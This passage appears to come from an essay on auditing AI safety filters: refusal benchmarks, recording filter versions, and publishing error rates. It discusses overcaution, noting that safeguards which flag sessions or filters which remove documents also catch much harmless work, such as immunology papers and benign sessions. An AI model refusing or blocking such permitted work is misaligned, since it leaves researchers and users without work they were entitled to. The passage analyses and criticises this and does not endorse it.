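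*RefusalBench* (2026) includes a smaller set of 15 prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. One failure in a single pass gives 93.3%, so in practice the model has to refuse all 15. The set excludes any prompt that mentions a defensive or medical purpose. This makes the right answer clear, but it leaves out the overlap with legitimate work, where the moderation cases predict trouble. Both this set and the larger one also consist of prompts, whereas a training-data filter needs labeled documents, especially harmless papers from fields next to the hazard.

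Another practice is to keep a record of versions. Jigsaw changed Perspective without announcement, and researchers found out by scoring the same sentences again. For a hazard filter, the record would contain the definition, the guidelines, the blocklist, the classifier, the threshold and the corpus each version filtered. A change in any of these can alter what the filter removes while the definition stays the same. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier along with the blocklist, the share of second-stage documents they removed fell by nearly half. Anyone relying on a claim that a model lacks some knowledge would need to know which version the developer used.

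Publishing error rates would add the most, though platforms aren't a good model for this. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms rarely release their internal test sets and usually keep the data behind their enforcement thresholds private. The figures developers publish can also be mistaken for error rates. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but this counts correct and mistaken flags together. If the rate were 5% and one session in a thousand were dangerous, at least 49 of every 50 flagged sessions would be harmless.

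Error rates for each field would be more useful than a single total, and publishing them carries little risk. A developer can report what share of harmless immunology papers its filter removed without publishing any hazardous papers.
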